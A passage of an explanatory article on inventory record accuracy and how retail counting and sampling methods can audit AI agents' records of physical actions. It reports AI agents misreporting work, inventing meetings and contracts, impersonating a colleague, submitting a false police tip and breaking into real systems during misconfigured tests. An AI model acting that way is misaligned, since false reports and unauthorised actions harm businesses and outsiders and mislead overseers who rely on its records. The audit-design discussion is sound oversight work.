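The newest models mostly corrected this but often mislabelled tasks they had finished. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were right 74–100% of the time in mid-task and 48–64% after completion. Every wrong tag after completion described finished work as unfinished. Some of these cases involved handovers to a human, where an agent might reasonably regard the customer's problem as unsolved. The GPT-6 Astra results ignore a formatting error that made all its tags unreadable to the strict version of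 the scoring software.

When an agent reports finished work as unfinished, other software that uses the tag to decide whether to continue may repeat the action, as an agent does when it retries after a lost reply. A record with few false reports of success can still be wrong because it lists finished actions as unfinished.

Agents also leave reports out. Four of the eleven models that completed the full set of telecom tasks gave the tag at about 10% or fewer of the points where they should have. In a separate set of 12 scripted scenarios, models often omitted the report in the middle of a task or called the next tool instead. An auditor would have no statement to check at those points.

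### A shop with invented meetings

In Project Vend, Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, to move an agent from simulated customers to a real shop. In the first phase, in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small office shop for about a month under the name Claudius. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, where nobody by that name worked. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next day it promised to deliver products to customers itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it wrote in its notes that Anthropic's security team had met with it and explained the confusion as an April Fool's joke, but no such meeting took place.

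The false note may be the most serious of these for a business. The shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so Claudius relied on notes for important information. An invented meeting in the notes can affect later decisions, much as the error from an unnoticed theft carries forward in a running total.

People noticed these inventions quickly, partly because they were strange and partly because Claudius told them to people who could check them. Andon Labs, for example, knew it had nobody named Sarah. A false report of 24 cans on a shelf is much harder to notice, and may never reach anyone who has looked at the shelf.

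In the second phase, Anthropic used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 and gave Claudius better tools, including an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. The new instructions also required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Its quoted prices rose and its delivery estimates grew longer, but both were more realistic. A required check can therefore improve what an agent promises, but it doesn't confirm that a promised delivery took place. People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves.

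Anthropic also added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Cash used the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. In one overnight exchange, Cash announced an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents", and Claudius enthusiastically confirmed it. The business eventually had machines in three cities on two continents. Agreement between agents that share a model is poor evidence that an action happened, especially if neither has checked anything outside the conversation.

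Claudius accepted unsupported claims from people as well. When an employee claimed that an entire part of the company had voted for one name for the manager, Claudius believed it and eventually announced that a member of staff had been elected CEO. An agent that records a refill on an employee's word relies on the same kind of evidence, although most employees have less reason to trick it.

Before Project Vend, Andon Labs had built Vending-Bench, in which an AI model runs a simulated vending-machine business. False reports are much easier to find in a simulation because the stock exists only as data, so the software can always compare the agent's claim with the true quantity. But the simulation leaves out human errors, such as an employee forgetting a box or a customer putting a drink back in the wrong place. Anthropic cites the limits of simulation as part of its reason for trying a real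 shop.

### A lease, some tea and 6,000 napkins

Andon Labs later opened larger businesses. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent makes the decisions, other agents handle purchasing, logistics and customer messages, and people do the physical work. This adds another step at which a report can go wrong, since the lead agent may know about a purchase only from another agent's account.

PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* recounts an NBC News interview with Luna, the agent at the San Francisco shop Andon Market. Luna told a reporter that the shop sold tea, which it did not. It also claimed to have signed the shop's lease, although the law required a human notary. Luna used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for text and Google's Gemini Flash-Lite for speech. Flash-Lite is faster and cheaper but more easily confused, so it may be partly to blame if Luna answered by voice.

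The two claims would need different checks. Anyone can look for tea on the shelves. The lease is harder to check because the shop did have premises, so finding a valid lease would seem to support Luna's story, even though the story was wrong about who had signed it. A log that credits an agent with a person's work has the same problem, since a full shelf doesn't show who arranged the refill.

An agent called Mona manages a café in Stockholm and sends instructions to the baristas through Slack. It ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for the small café, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, blamed the limited context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. When earlier orders drop out of the window, Mona has no memory of placing them.

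When an agent forgets an order, its record, at least in memory, shows fewer orders than it placed. The napkins are on their way, but the agent acts as if nobody has ordered any. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours, paying $106 in delivery fees. Petersson's explanation would account for this, though an agent could also place ten small orders through bad planning. Keeping a lasting list of open orders and checking it before each purchase would help to distinguish forgetting from bad planning.

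Mona also missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place emergency orders elsewhere. One of these arrived at five in the morning, and a barista had to come in on a day off. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) mentions a delivery at that hour to a locked door. An agent that added goods to the stock at their scheduled delivery time would have recorded ingredients as in stock while they were still outside.

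The café could not use some of Mona's orders. Andon Labs' own account, quoted by Willison (2026), includes 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes intended for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the stranger purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame". These orders were real, and the records of them may have been accurate. The agent was wrong about the kitchen, which is a different fault from claiming an action that never happened.

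These businesses are also unusually easy to watch. Baristas work beside the shelves, reporters visit, and staff can see that a bread delivery is missing when they start making sandwiches. The café still made fewer than ten sales on most days in November 2026 (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). An agent responsible for hundreds of actions a day across several shops would have far fewer people checking each one, so the errors that people happened to notice at the café don't show how many a larger business would catch.

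### Real actions that nobody knew about

Agents can also affect the outside world without the people responsible for them realising it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

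On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form saying it might have information about one of them. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

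That was 81 days after the submission. The dates don't show how much of the delay came before Anthropic found the tip, but the police criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The website had a record of the tip throughout, but neither organisation had a reason to look for it, because Anthropic's staff did not expect a test to contact the police and the police did not expect tips from an AI model.

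Another incident took longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude entered other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. A reader who trusted those instructions would have mistaken the log of a real break-in for that of an exercise.

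Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved real access. Staff came across these in August while collecting material for an outside evaluator. One of them contained evidence of a fourth break-in, from January, and had gone unchecked for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

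## Why an overstated record stays hidden

An overstated stock record can go unnoticed for months because it prevents the delivery that would bring someone to the shelf, where they could see the shortage.

### How a product freezes

Many shops use software that orders more of a product when its recorded stock, plus anything already on order, falls to a set level called the reorder point.

Suppose the reorder point for beans is 10 cans. The record shows 14, but the shop has only two because thieves have taken 12. When customers buy those two, the shelf is empty and the record falls to 12. Since 12 is above 10, the software orders nothing. With no deliveries to add and no sales to subtract, the record stays at 12 until somebody looks at the shelf or wonders why the beans have stopped selling. Researchers call this inventory freezing.

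Once the shelf is empty, the recorded stock is all phantom stock. If there are more phantom units than the reorder point, the software never orders again and the product freezes. If there are fewer, the software still orders, but too late.

An understated record instead causes overstocking. If the record shows two cans and the shop has 14, the software reorders too early. The extra stock costs money and takes up space, and with fresh food it causes waste, but customers can still buy beans and each sale still updates the record. If the record reaches zero while cans remain, the next sale takes it to minus one, which is an obvious error.

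Counts at one European retailer fit this difference. *Inventory Inaccuracy in Retailing*, a report by Rekik, Syntetos and Glock for the industry group ECR, followed about 27,000 product records there for more than three months. Staff corrected the records at the start, then counted repeatedly without correcting them again. Overstated records accumulated, while the share of understated ones stayed roughly stable. Over the whole period, 8.8% of the products had no stock at any count and sold nothing, though that figure may include products the retailer no longer wanted to order. *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Model for Inventory Level Estimation in Retail Marketing* (2016) also found products that seemed to have frozen, at a grocery chain in Ecuador.

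### Small losses, large stockouts

Kang and Gershwin simulated a year of inventory for one product, with no physical counts during the year. Customers want 10 units a day on average, with a standard deviation of two. The shop orders 50 units at a time, and a delivery takes three days. The reorder point is 41 units, which covers three days of average demand (30 units) and leaves 11 units of safety stock for busier days. With no theft, the shop misses only 0.5% of sales. They then let units disappear at random without changing the record, and averaged the results of 500 runs at each rate of loss.

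When losses equalled 1% of demand, or one unit every ten days, the shop missed 17% of its sales. Over a year, that is about 36 units stolen and about 620 that customers wanted but could not buy. When losses reached 2.4% of demand, the shop missed more than half of its sales.

A version of the model without any randomness gives similar results and shows the order of events. If $w$ is daily demand, $v$ the daily loss, $L$ the delivery time, $Q$ the order quantity and $R$ the reorder point, the shelf first runs empty after approximately

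$$t_1 \approx \frac{R - wL}{v} + \frac{Q}{w+v}$$

days. For a loss of 1%, this is 11/0.1 + 50/10.1, or about 115 days. For almost four months, the thefts only use up the safety stock, and no customer notices anything. After that, each delivery sells out before the next one arrives, and the gaps grow longer because the software orders a little later every time. A complete freeze requires more than 41 phantom units, which takes over a year at one unit every ten days. Most of the 17% therefore comes from these recurring gaps. At slightly higher rates of loss, the freeze arrives within the year and missed sales climb steeply.

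Faster deliveries make the problem worse. A shop that gets its goods immediately needs less safety stock, so Kang and Gershwin lowered its reorder point until it again missed 0.5% of sales when there was no theft. With a loss of 1%, this shop froze on day 95 on average and missed three quarters of the year's sales. The average was day 225 with a delivery time of one day, and day 349 with two days. When the reorder point is low, a small error is enough to freeze the product. A shop with slower deliveries also often has an order on its way when the shelf empties, and sales restart when it arrives. An AI agent that orders small quantities at the last moment to save money would have as little protection as the shop with instant deliveries.

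Holding more stock only delays the problem, and the record keeps drifting from the actual stock. To keep missed sales at 0.5% for the year, the shop in the main example would have to raise its reorder point from 41 to 73 at a stock loss of 1%, and to 145 at 3%.

Real shops probably lose less than these simulations suggest, because somebody would notice that a product selling 10 units a day had vanished. DeHoratius and Raman ran a simulation based on data from the retailer they studied and estimated that frozen products cost it about 1.1% of annual sales, though they thought the true loss was higher.

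### What happened when one store counted

Rekik and colleagues tested the effect of a real count in two small city-centre stores of the British supermarket chain. The retailer helped match the stores, and a coin toss decided which one to count. Both had counted their stock about six months earlier. The study compared sales of the 5,657 products that both stores sold, over the two months before and the two months after the new count.

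Average sales per product fell from £4.21 to £3.53 in the store without a count and from £3.96 to £3.67 in the counted store. The fall in the counted store was about 40p smaller, or 11% of the £3.53 in the other store.

The benefit grew from 33p to 55p after the first month, although the researchers had expected it to fade. Freezing could explain a delay, since correcting a record only triggers an order, and customers may need time to notice that a product is back. But sales in both stores were unusually low in the second month, so the pattern is hard to interpret.

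The whole gain came from products with overstated records. Their sales were about £1.05 higher, which is 32% of the average for all products. Products with accurate or understated records showed no significant change. The count also involved tidying the store, but if tidiness had raised sales, products with accurate records should have gained too.

The gain was about 81p for perishable products and 20p for long-lasting ones. Perishables sell far more per product, though, so the gains are close as a share of expected sales, at roughly 13% and 11%.

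All of this evidence comes from one pair of stores. The number of products does little to make up for this, because any other change in the counted store, such as a better manager or a competitor closing nearby, could have affected thousands of them at once. Freezing fits the results, but nobody observed it directly. The study has no data on which shelves were empty before the count, or on whether the corrected records led to new orders.

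The 32% estimate is less reliable than the 11% estimate. The published regression labels products "overstated" or "understated" only in the counted store after the count, so it compares overstated products with accurate ones without subtracting any earlier difference between them. If overstated products already sold better before the count, some of that difference would appear as a gain. In the chain's wider data, products with higher sales do tend slightly towards overstated records.

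The ECR report compared pairs of stores at seven European retailers and also found that counting raises sales, which were between 4% and 8% higher in the counted stores. Unlike the British experiment, it found that correcting a record raised sales whether the record had been too high or too low. The retailers' explanation was that unrecorded stock often sits in the back room. An employee who finds an empty shelf looks the product up on a handheld device, sees a stock of zero, and reorders it instead of searching, so customers cannot buy the goods in the back room. The report covers many more stores than the British experiment, but it mostly compares sales after the count and does not try to establish causes.

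People discover an understated record only if the extra goods are somewhere they will be come across. In the clothing warehouse that Kull and colleagues studied, people probably discovered overstated records sooner. In both settings, people find an error when following the record takes them to the place where it is wrong.

### Five days without beans

An agent can freeze a product much faster than a thief can. Suppose one shop in the invented group has 40 cans of beans left, and the agent orders 48 more whenever the stock plus any open order is 40 or less. Customers want 12 cans a day, and the supplier takes two days to deliver. On Monday morning the agent looks up the supplier's price, records "48 reordered, arriving Wednesday", and never sends the order.

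| Day | What happens | Recorded stock at closing | Recorded as on order | Cans in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The agent records the order; customers buy 12 | 28 | 48 | 28 |
| Tuesday | Stock plus open order is 76 at opening, so the agent orders nothing; customers buy 12 | 16 | 48 | 16 |
| Wednesday | The agent adds the 48 cans at the scheduled time; customers buy 12 | 52 | 0 | 4 |
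| Thursday | Customers buy the last 4 and want 8 more | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Friday | Nobody can buy any | 48 | 0 | 0 |

The recorded stock is now stuck at 48, above the reorder point. A single false entry caused this in four days, whereas theft of one unit every ten days would take more than a year.

The product would also have frozen if the agent had waited for proof of delivery. By Thursday evening the record would show no cans in the shop and 48 on order, still a total of 48. But an order two days overdue is easy to list for someone to chase, and the agent removed that warning when it recorded the delivery as received.

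Later plans then rely on the overstated entry. The shop sold 40 cans in the week, although customers wanted 60. An agent that forecasts from sales would expect demand of eight cans a day instead of 12. It might then give the shelf space to another product, or cut the price of beans to clear 48 cans that do not exist.

If the agent had recorded on Monday that it had not placed the order, it could have ordered on Tuesday, and the cans would have arrived on Thursday morning with four still on the shelf. If it had instead placed the order but recorded a failure, it would have ordered again on Tuesday and received 96 cans in total, a surplus of four days' stock. But in that case, a delivery missing from the shop's records would have arrived on Wednesday.

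### How agents treat their own entries

A reorder rule can't check the number it is given, but an AI agent could. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a false entry affects an agent that can check. They paused tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, just after an agent had changed a database. They then kept or reversed the change, and separately made the log report a success or a failure. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 took over and tried to finish the task.

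When the change was missing, the models completed 45% of tasks if the log correctly recorded a failure and 28% if it recorded a success. When the change was present, they completed 49% if the log was correct and 38% if it wrongly recorded a failure. A false success therefore lowered completion by 17 percentage points, and a false failure lowered it by 11. Some of this may come from the wording, because the failure message said explicitly that no data had changed, while the success message was whatever the app normally returned.

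The same researchers tried two ways of repairing a log after an agent entered a wrong value in a planning task. When they added a note that named the mistake and gave the right value, the next model got 66% of the remaining entries right, compared with 51% when they added an empty note of the same length. Rewriting the log as if the agent had entered the right value lowered the share from 50% to 44%. For the beans, this suggests leaving the original entry in place and adding "Monday's order was never sent" to the log.

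An agent can also stall while waiting for something. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. As long as it treated the question as asked, it had no reason to ask again.

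Evidence against the mistake is often available. The same study examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together, and Claude labelled the errors. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the task failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the study covered only failed runs, these figures leave out agents that noticed a mistake and recovered. Still, they suggest that two days without selling any beans might not make an agent question its record.

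*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that when software condenses conversations into facts to store in memory, it can turn a tentative remark into a flat statement. A supplier's "should be with you on Wednesday" could become "delivered Wednesday", and the record would no longer show that it was a guess. In all five models tested, one wrong memory carried through every later step that depended on it.

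An overstated record does more harm when the agent has nothing else to consult. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted false values in one model's memory. These values raised the rate of wrong answers by 68 percentage points when the model had no other source, and by 10 points when other records or saved images still held the right answer. For the beans, the second source would have to be something other than the agent's own entries.

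### Which false reports come to light

Many false reports are soon discovered because somebody tries to use what is missing. A customer whose refund never arrives will check the bank account and complain. If an online customer had reserved six cans of beans for Friday, an employee would have gone to the shelf and found it empty. But shoppers who were never promised beans may buy chickpeas instead of complaining.

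In one run of *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulated vending-machine business, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that its orders had arrived before they had. When it told another agent to restock the machine, it immediately got errors, but it misunderstood the problem. It searched for a support team that did not exist and then tried to close the business. An error message shows that something is wrong, but the agent still has to work out which entry in its records caused it.

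An overstated record is most likely to go uncorrected when it stops people from doing the task it records. For example, nobody places an order or checks a fridge if the record shows it has already been done. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tested four open models as assistants without any tools and found that 8.7% of their replies claimed an action that had not happened, such as setting a reminder. A user who trusts that reply stops trying to remember the appointment and discovers the error only after missing it.

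A false report can go uncorrected even when it makes the stock record too low. Suppose the agent records that staff threw out six expired salads, but the salads are still on the shelf. The record shows zero, so the agent has no reason to ask staff again to throw them out. If a customer buys one, the sale takes the stock record below zero and reveals the error, but by then the shop has sold expired food.

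## Finding gaps by counting

During a count, someone checks the shelf even if nothing in the record suggests a problem, so a count can reveal a frozen product, or salads that are still there although the system shows them as thrown out. But counting takes time, counters make mistakes, and stock often moves during the count.

### Full counts, cycle counts and walks

In a full count, staff count everything at one point in time, usually once a year for the company's accounts. GAO's *Executive Guide* (2002), from the audit office of the US Congress, describes how seven large companies, including Boeing, FedEx and 3M, counted stock at 12 sites. The four sites that relied on full counts all shut down their warehouses to do them. O'Reilly's *Streamline the Physical Count Process*, part of an accounting handbook, calls the full count highly disruptive and inaccurate.

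The other eight sites used cycle counts, which cover part of the stock at a time until staff have counted everything. The most common method was to work through the building row by row. At one site, software randomly picked products not yet counted that year. At another, staff counted the 25 most valuable uncounted products each day.

Cycle counts can also cover some products more often than others. In the usual scheme, staff sort products into classes A, B and C by price, sales, or price times sales, and count the A items most often. One electronics plant in GAO's study used four classes, based on value times turnover. It counted the top 10% of items four times a year, the next 20% three times, the next 30% twice and the remaining 40% once. For every 1,000 items, that makes 2,000 counts a year, including 400 for the top 100 items.

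A value class reflects how much an error might cost, not how likely one is. In the grocery stores that Rekik and colleagues studied, expensive products had slightly smaller errors than cheap ones. Scheduling counts by price alone would therefore mean checking the most accurate records most often. That can still make sense for medicines or watches, where a single missing unit matters.

Many shops also use zero-balance walks, in which an employee goes through the aisles and notes every empty shelf. If the record shows stock but there is none in the back room either, the record is overstated. This is quicker than counting because the employee only has to look for empty shelves. However, a walk can't find an understated record, or an overstated one while some stock remains. Since walks lead staff to correct only overstated records, the records tend to become too low over time.

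### Counting while the shop is open

A count and a record can only be compared if they refer to the same moment. Suppose the record shows 30 cans of beans at eight in the morning, and an employee counts 26 at ten. If customers bought four cans in between, the record was correct.

Sites close the warehouse for full counts so that stock doesn't move while it is being counted. Sites that cycle count keep working and use other methods. Some count at night or at weekends, and some trace each product's movements during the day and adjust for them. At one distribution centre, the software put a "hold" on each product due for counting, and with a few exceptions nobody could add or remove units until the counter had finished.

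A shop can't stop customers from picking up stock during a count. Someone may be carrying four cans to the till, and because those cans are off the shelf but not yet in the sales data, the count comes up four short. Counting soon after opening, before the day's delivery, keeps this error small.

### Blind counts

In a blind count, the counter knows which product to count and where it is, but not how many units the record shows. GAO gives two reasons for withholding that number. A counter who knows it may glance at the shelf, decide that the number looks about right and copy it down. The number can also mislead someone who does count. If the record shows 1 and the counter finds one box of 20 items, the counter may write 1.

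Ten of the 12 sites counted blind, meaning that counters could not see the recorded quantity. The other two showed it to counters so that they could investigate a difference while still at the shelf. Both of these sites used full-time counters, who had less reason to hide a shortage because they had no other warehouse duties.

Separating the counters from the people who handle the stock or its records serves the same purpose. For example, the Florida Department of Children and Families' *Physical Inventory Techniques* (2022) requires that barcoded supplies be counted by staff who don't make the entries in the stock system. The companies GAO studied also held counters responsible for counting correctly, but not for whether their counts matched the records. Counters who were blamed for mismatches would soon learn to avoid finding them.

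A counter who works only from a list of recorded stock will never find goods that the list leaves out. Most of GAO's sites therefore also checked in the opposite direction, picking goods from the warehouse floor and looking up their records. GAO's *Inventory Management* (1988) reports that, without this check, the US Air Force may have overstated its accuracy by assuming that a record was correct if it showed no stock and no storage location.

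### Choosing what to count at dm

A shop that can count only a few hundred products each morning must choose which ones. *Evaluating Count Prioritization Procedures for Improving Inventory Accuracy in Retail Stores* (DeHoratius, Holzapfel and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of choosing at dm, a chain of more than 3,600 home and personal care shops in 13 European countries. The law requires dm to count every item at least once a year. Its stores also did zero-balance walks, and each store got a daily list of suspicious products, such as those with negative recorded stock or an unusually long time without a sale.

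In spring 2017, 50 students counted about 500 products in each of 10 German stores, two days a week for eight weeks. They worked in pairs, with both members counting the same products as a check. They searched the shelf, other displays, the back room and nearby shelves, and left the goods and the records as they found them. The researchers treated the first two weeks as practice and based their comparison on a count from the third week.

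In that count, 31% of the records were wrong, ranging from 19% to 45% across stores. Every store had more overstated records than understated ones. Unknown stockouts, where the record shows stock but the store has none, affected 0.4% to 2.0% of products.

The researchers then ranked the products in several ways, using only data from before the count, and worked out what each store would have found by counting the top 4% of each list. The rule-based lists sort products by one simple figure. The model-based lists come from software that estimates how likely each possible stock level is. The table shows the lists that did best and those close enough to the best that the difference could be due to chance.

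| Products at the top of the list | Any wrong record | Overstated record | Understated record | Unknown stockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most sales since the last count | best | best | best | |
| Highest recorded stock | | best | | |
| Largest expected error, judging by past counts | | best | best | |
| Longest time since the last count | | | best | |
| Lowest recorded stock | | | | best |
| Longest time without a sale, compared with the forecast | | | | |
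| Model that treats low sales as a sign of low stock | best | best | best | best |
| Model that ignores this sign | | | best | |

The stores would have found 8.7% of all wrong records by counting the 4% of products with the most sales since their last count, over twice as many as by counting a random 4%. In a typical dm store, which has about 10,000 products, that is 400 counts. At an error rate of 31%, those counts would uncover roughly 270 wrong records, compared with about 125 from a random list, but would miss more than nine in ten errors.

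The best rule for finding unknown stockouts was to count the products with the lowest recorded stock. Counting 4% of products this way would have found 42% of the unknown stockouts. DeHoratius and colleagues describe this as more than eight times the result of random selection, but a random 4% should find about 4%, so the factor is nearer ten. The same list would have found fewer wrong records overall than a random one.

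The two goals need different lists because errors and stockouts happen to different products. Products that sell quickly are handled more, so their records are wrong more often. But shops hold plenty of them, and an error of three units rarely empties a shelf of 60. A record showing two units in stock may have had few chances to go wrong, but if it is wrong, the shelf could easily be empty.

More surprisingly, a long time without sales was a poor guide to stockouts, even though nothing sells from an empty shelf. The researchers suggest that dm's daily lists had already caught most of these cases. A retailer without such lists might get a different result, so these rankings apply to errors that remain after a retailer's existing checks.

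A store with both goals can split its list, taking some products from the top of the sales ranking and the rest from those with the lowest recorded stock. These mixed lists did better than similar mixtures made with the more complicated model. But the model did well at every goal in the table, while a manager using simple rules has to pick the right rule for each goal.

Ordinary cycle counting, which picks the products that have gone longest without a count, did poorly except on understated records, where it was among the best methods. It eventually reaches every product, but it uses most of the day's counts on correct records.

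Zero-balance walks did better than dm's managers expected. A full walk takes about two hours in an average store, and the managers considered it inefficient because they thought most empty shelves had accurate records. In the students' data, 1.4% of products had empty shelves, and checking them would have found 2.6% of all wrong records. Since 31% of all records were wrong, this implies that more than half of the empty shelves had a wrong record. Lists of the same length based on sales or on the better model would have found 3.0–3.1% of wrong records.

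The stockout results rest on few cases, since a rate of 0.4% to 2.0% among 500 products means only two to ten stockouts per store. The study covers one retailer, and DeHoratius and colleagues simulated the lists on a single count without running them for months. If staff corrected the busiest products every day, those records would improve and the best list might change. The researchers estimate that better lists could increase dm's sales in Germany by up to €29 million a year, but this doesn't account for customers who already buy a substitute when a product is missing.

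### Errors that counting adds

Counting can also make correct records wrong. R. F. Rinehart's 1960 report for the US Army's Office of Ordnance Research found, according to Rekik and colleagues, that the procedures for correcting discrepancies caused about 80% of them. *On Inventory Record Accuracy* (Schrady, 1968) summarises the result for the US Navy: paperwork for incoming and outgoing goods caused about 20% of the total error in the records, and the physical inventory process caused the rest. An error of 20–25% remained after a count.

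Later Navy figures are lower, but they also show that a count can introduce errors or leave them in place. Schrady reports a 1967 study in which the physical inventory process introduced 55% of the error. Another Navy study put the error left after a count at 7%, although Schrady suspected that the true figure was higher.

Counting can cause most of the errors that remain in the records and still do more good than harm. Suppose 300 of 1,000 records are wrong, and a count corrects them all but introduces 20 new errors. Immediately afterwards, counting has caused 100% of the remaining errors, even though there are 280 fewer than before. That share falls as thefts and missed deliveries add other errors. The 80% therefore depends on when Rinehart looked, and Schrady does not explain how Rinehart assigned errors to causes. It also describes military depots of around 1960, so it is a poor guide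 to a supermarket where staff count with scanners. In the store experiments by Rekik and colleagues, sales rose after counts, which suggests that those counts corrected more errors than they introduced.

The problem continued after the 1960s. *Physical Inventory Programs of the Army and Navy Can Be Improved*, a 1978 GAO report, lists incorrect first counts, inexperienced staff and high turnover among the faults. At a Navy supply centre in Norfolk, GAO found that the way staff selected items and adjusted records after counts made the records look more accurate than they were and left some wrong for long periods.

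### Why a mismatch calls for a second count

When records are mostly accurate, many mismatches come from counting errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 records are wrong and a counter gets 2% of counts wrong. The counter will find nearly all of the 20 wrong records but will also miscount about 20 of the 980 correct ones, so about half of the mismatches will be false alarms. If the software replaces every record with the count, it will correct about 20 records and spoil about 20, leaving about as many wrong as before.

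A recount by someone else removes most of these false alarms. At one distribution centre in GAO's guide, a different counter had to repeat the count within eight hours. If the difference still exceeded $400, staff counted that product everywhere in the warehouse during the next shift. Other sites kept counting until two counts agreed. Two counters can still agree on a wrong number if both overlook the same box on a high shelf.

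Even a correct count can lead to a wrong adjustment. Suppose a clerk books in a delivery of 24 cans, which brings the back-room record to 60, but the cans are still on the loading dock. Two people count 36 in the back room, and both are right. If the clerk lowers the record to 36, it will be 24 too low as soon as someone brings the cans inside, because nobody will book them in again.

Looking for the cause first would prevent this. The sites in GAO's study checked each product's transaction history and its shipping and receiving documents, and most finished the same day or the next, because causes become harder to find with time. Four sites gave each cause a code, such as "receipt error" or "wrong location", to see which mistakes kept recurring. Many sites skipped the search for small differences and changed the record to match the count. That saves work, but a theft of two units a week might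 never exceed the limit that triggers a search. Delay can also hide theft. GAO's *Financial Management*, a 1999 report on US military depots, found that staff took so long to research differences that nobody was investigating possible thefts.

### Auditing an agent's actions

The same methods can check an agent's record of physical actions. In the invented example, the agent records 400 actions a day across a group of shops, and the staff have time to check 20 of them.

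Software outside the agent's control should draw the sample, and only after the agent has recorded the actions. If the agent knew in advance which refills someone would check, the sample would show how it behaves when it expects a check. If it chose the sample itself, it might leave out the actions it was unsure about.

The person who checks should not be the one who carried out the action, and should not see what the agent recorded. The auditor should ask "How many cans of beans are on the shelf, and how many are in the back room?", which requires a count, rather than "Did 24 cans of beans reach the shelf?", which the checker could answer with a quick yes. The auditor then compares the answer with the record, allowing for sales since the refill. The auditor should also request counts for some shelves where the agent recorded nothing that day. Otherwise, the checker could guess that every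 request means a refill, and nobody would find refills that happened without a record.

The question has to fit the action:

| Recorded action | What to ask | When |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of 48 cans | How many cans are on the loading dock? | Before staff unpack them |
| Refill of 24 cans | How many are on the shelf and in the back room? | Before the next refill |
| Transfer between two shops | How many does each shop have? | Soon after the recorded arrival |
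| Disposal of six expired salads | How many salads are on the shelf, and what are their dates? | The same day |

A count on Monday or Tuesday would not have exposed the order for 48 cans that the agent never sent, because the false entry was in the "on order" column. Checking that column requires asking the supplier. Schrady noticed the same weakness in the Navy, where buyers relied on both the quantity on hand and the quantity on order, but regular checks covered only the quantity on hand.

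Which 20 actions to check depends on the goal, as it did at dm. To find the most false entries, the auditor might favour actions involving the busiest products, employees or suppliers. To prevent the most harm, the auditor would favour actions whose failure could stay hidden or be costly, such as refills of products with little recorded stock, disposals of expired food and large deliveries. These are only starting points, because an agent's false reports may not follow the same pattern as errors in stock records.

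A sample weighted in this way gives a misleading overall error rate unless the auditor corrects for the weighting. Suppose 40 of the 400 daily actions are high-risk, and staff check 10 of those and 10 of the other 360, choosing at random within each group. After 30 days, the results might look like this:

| Group | Actions recorded | Actions checked | False entries found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
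| High-risk | 1,200 | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| Other | 10,800 | 300 | 3 | 1% |

Dividing the 18 false entries by the 600 checks gives 3%. But high-risk actions make up half of the checks and only a tenth of the actions. Weighting each group by its share of all actions gives

$$0.1 \times 5\% + 0.9 \times 1\% = 1.4\%$$

This only works if every action has some chance of being selected. If staff checked only the high-risk group, they would learn nothing about the other 90% of actions and could not tell if they had misjudged where the risk was.

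The estimate is still rough. Three false entries in 300 checks fit a true rate anywhere between about 0.2% and 2.9%. Rare errors also take a long time to show up at all. If a share $p$ of actions is false, the chance of finding at least one in $n$ random checks is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At the 7% rate of false success reports in tau2-bench, 42 checks, or just over two days at 20 a day, give a 95% chance of finding at least one. At one false entry in 300, the rate estimated for supermarket staff, the same chance requires about 900 checks, or 45 days. A week of checks that finds no false entries therefore provides little information about an agent that is already fairly reliable.

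With an agent that reliable, the checkers' mistakes can outnumber the agent's. If they get one check in 100 wrong, those 900 checks will turn up about nine false alarms and three real errors. A second person should therefore review each apparent error before anyone blames the agent or changes the record. If the error is real, the auditor can look for its cause in the tool-call log and give it a code, such as "no call made", "employee confirmed without acting" or "supplier did not deliver". The correction should go in as a new entry beside the original, as the results of Pakhomov and colleagues suggest.

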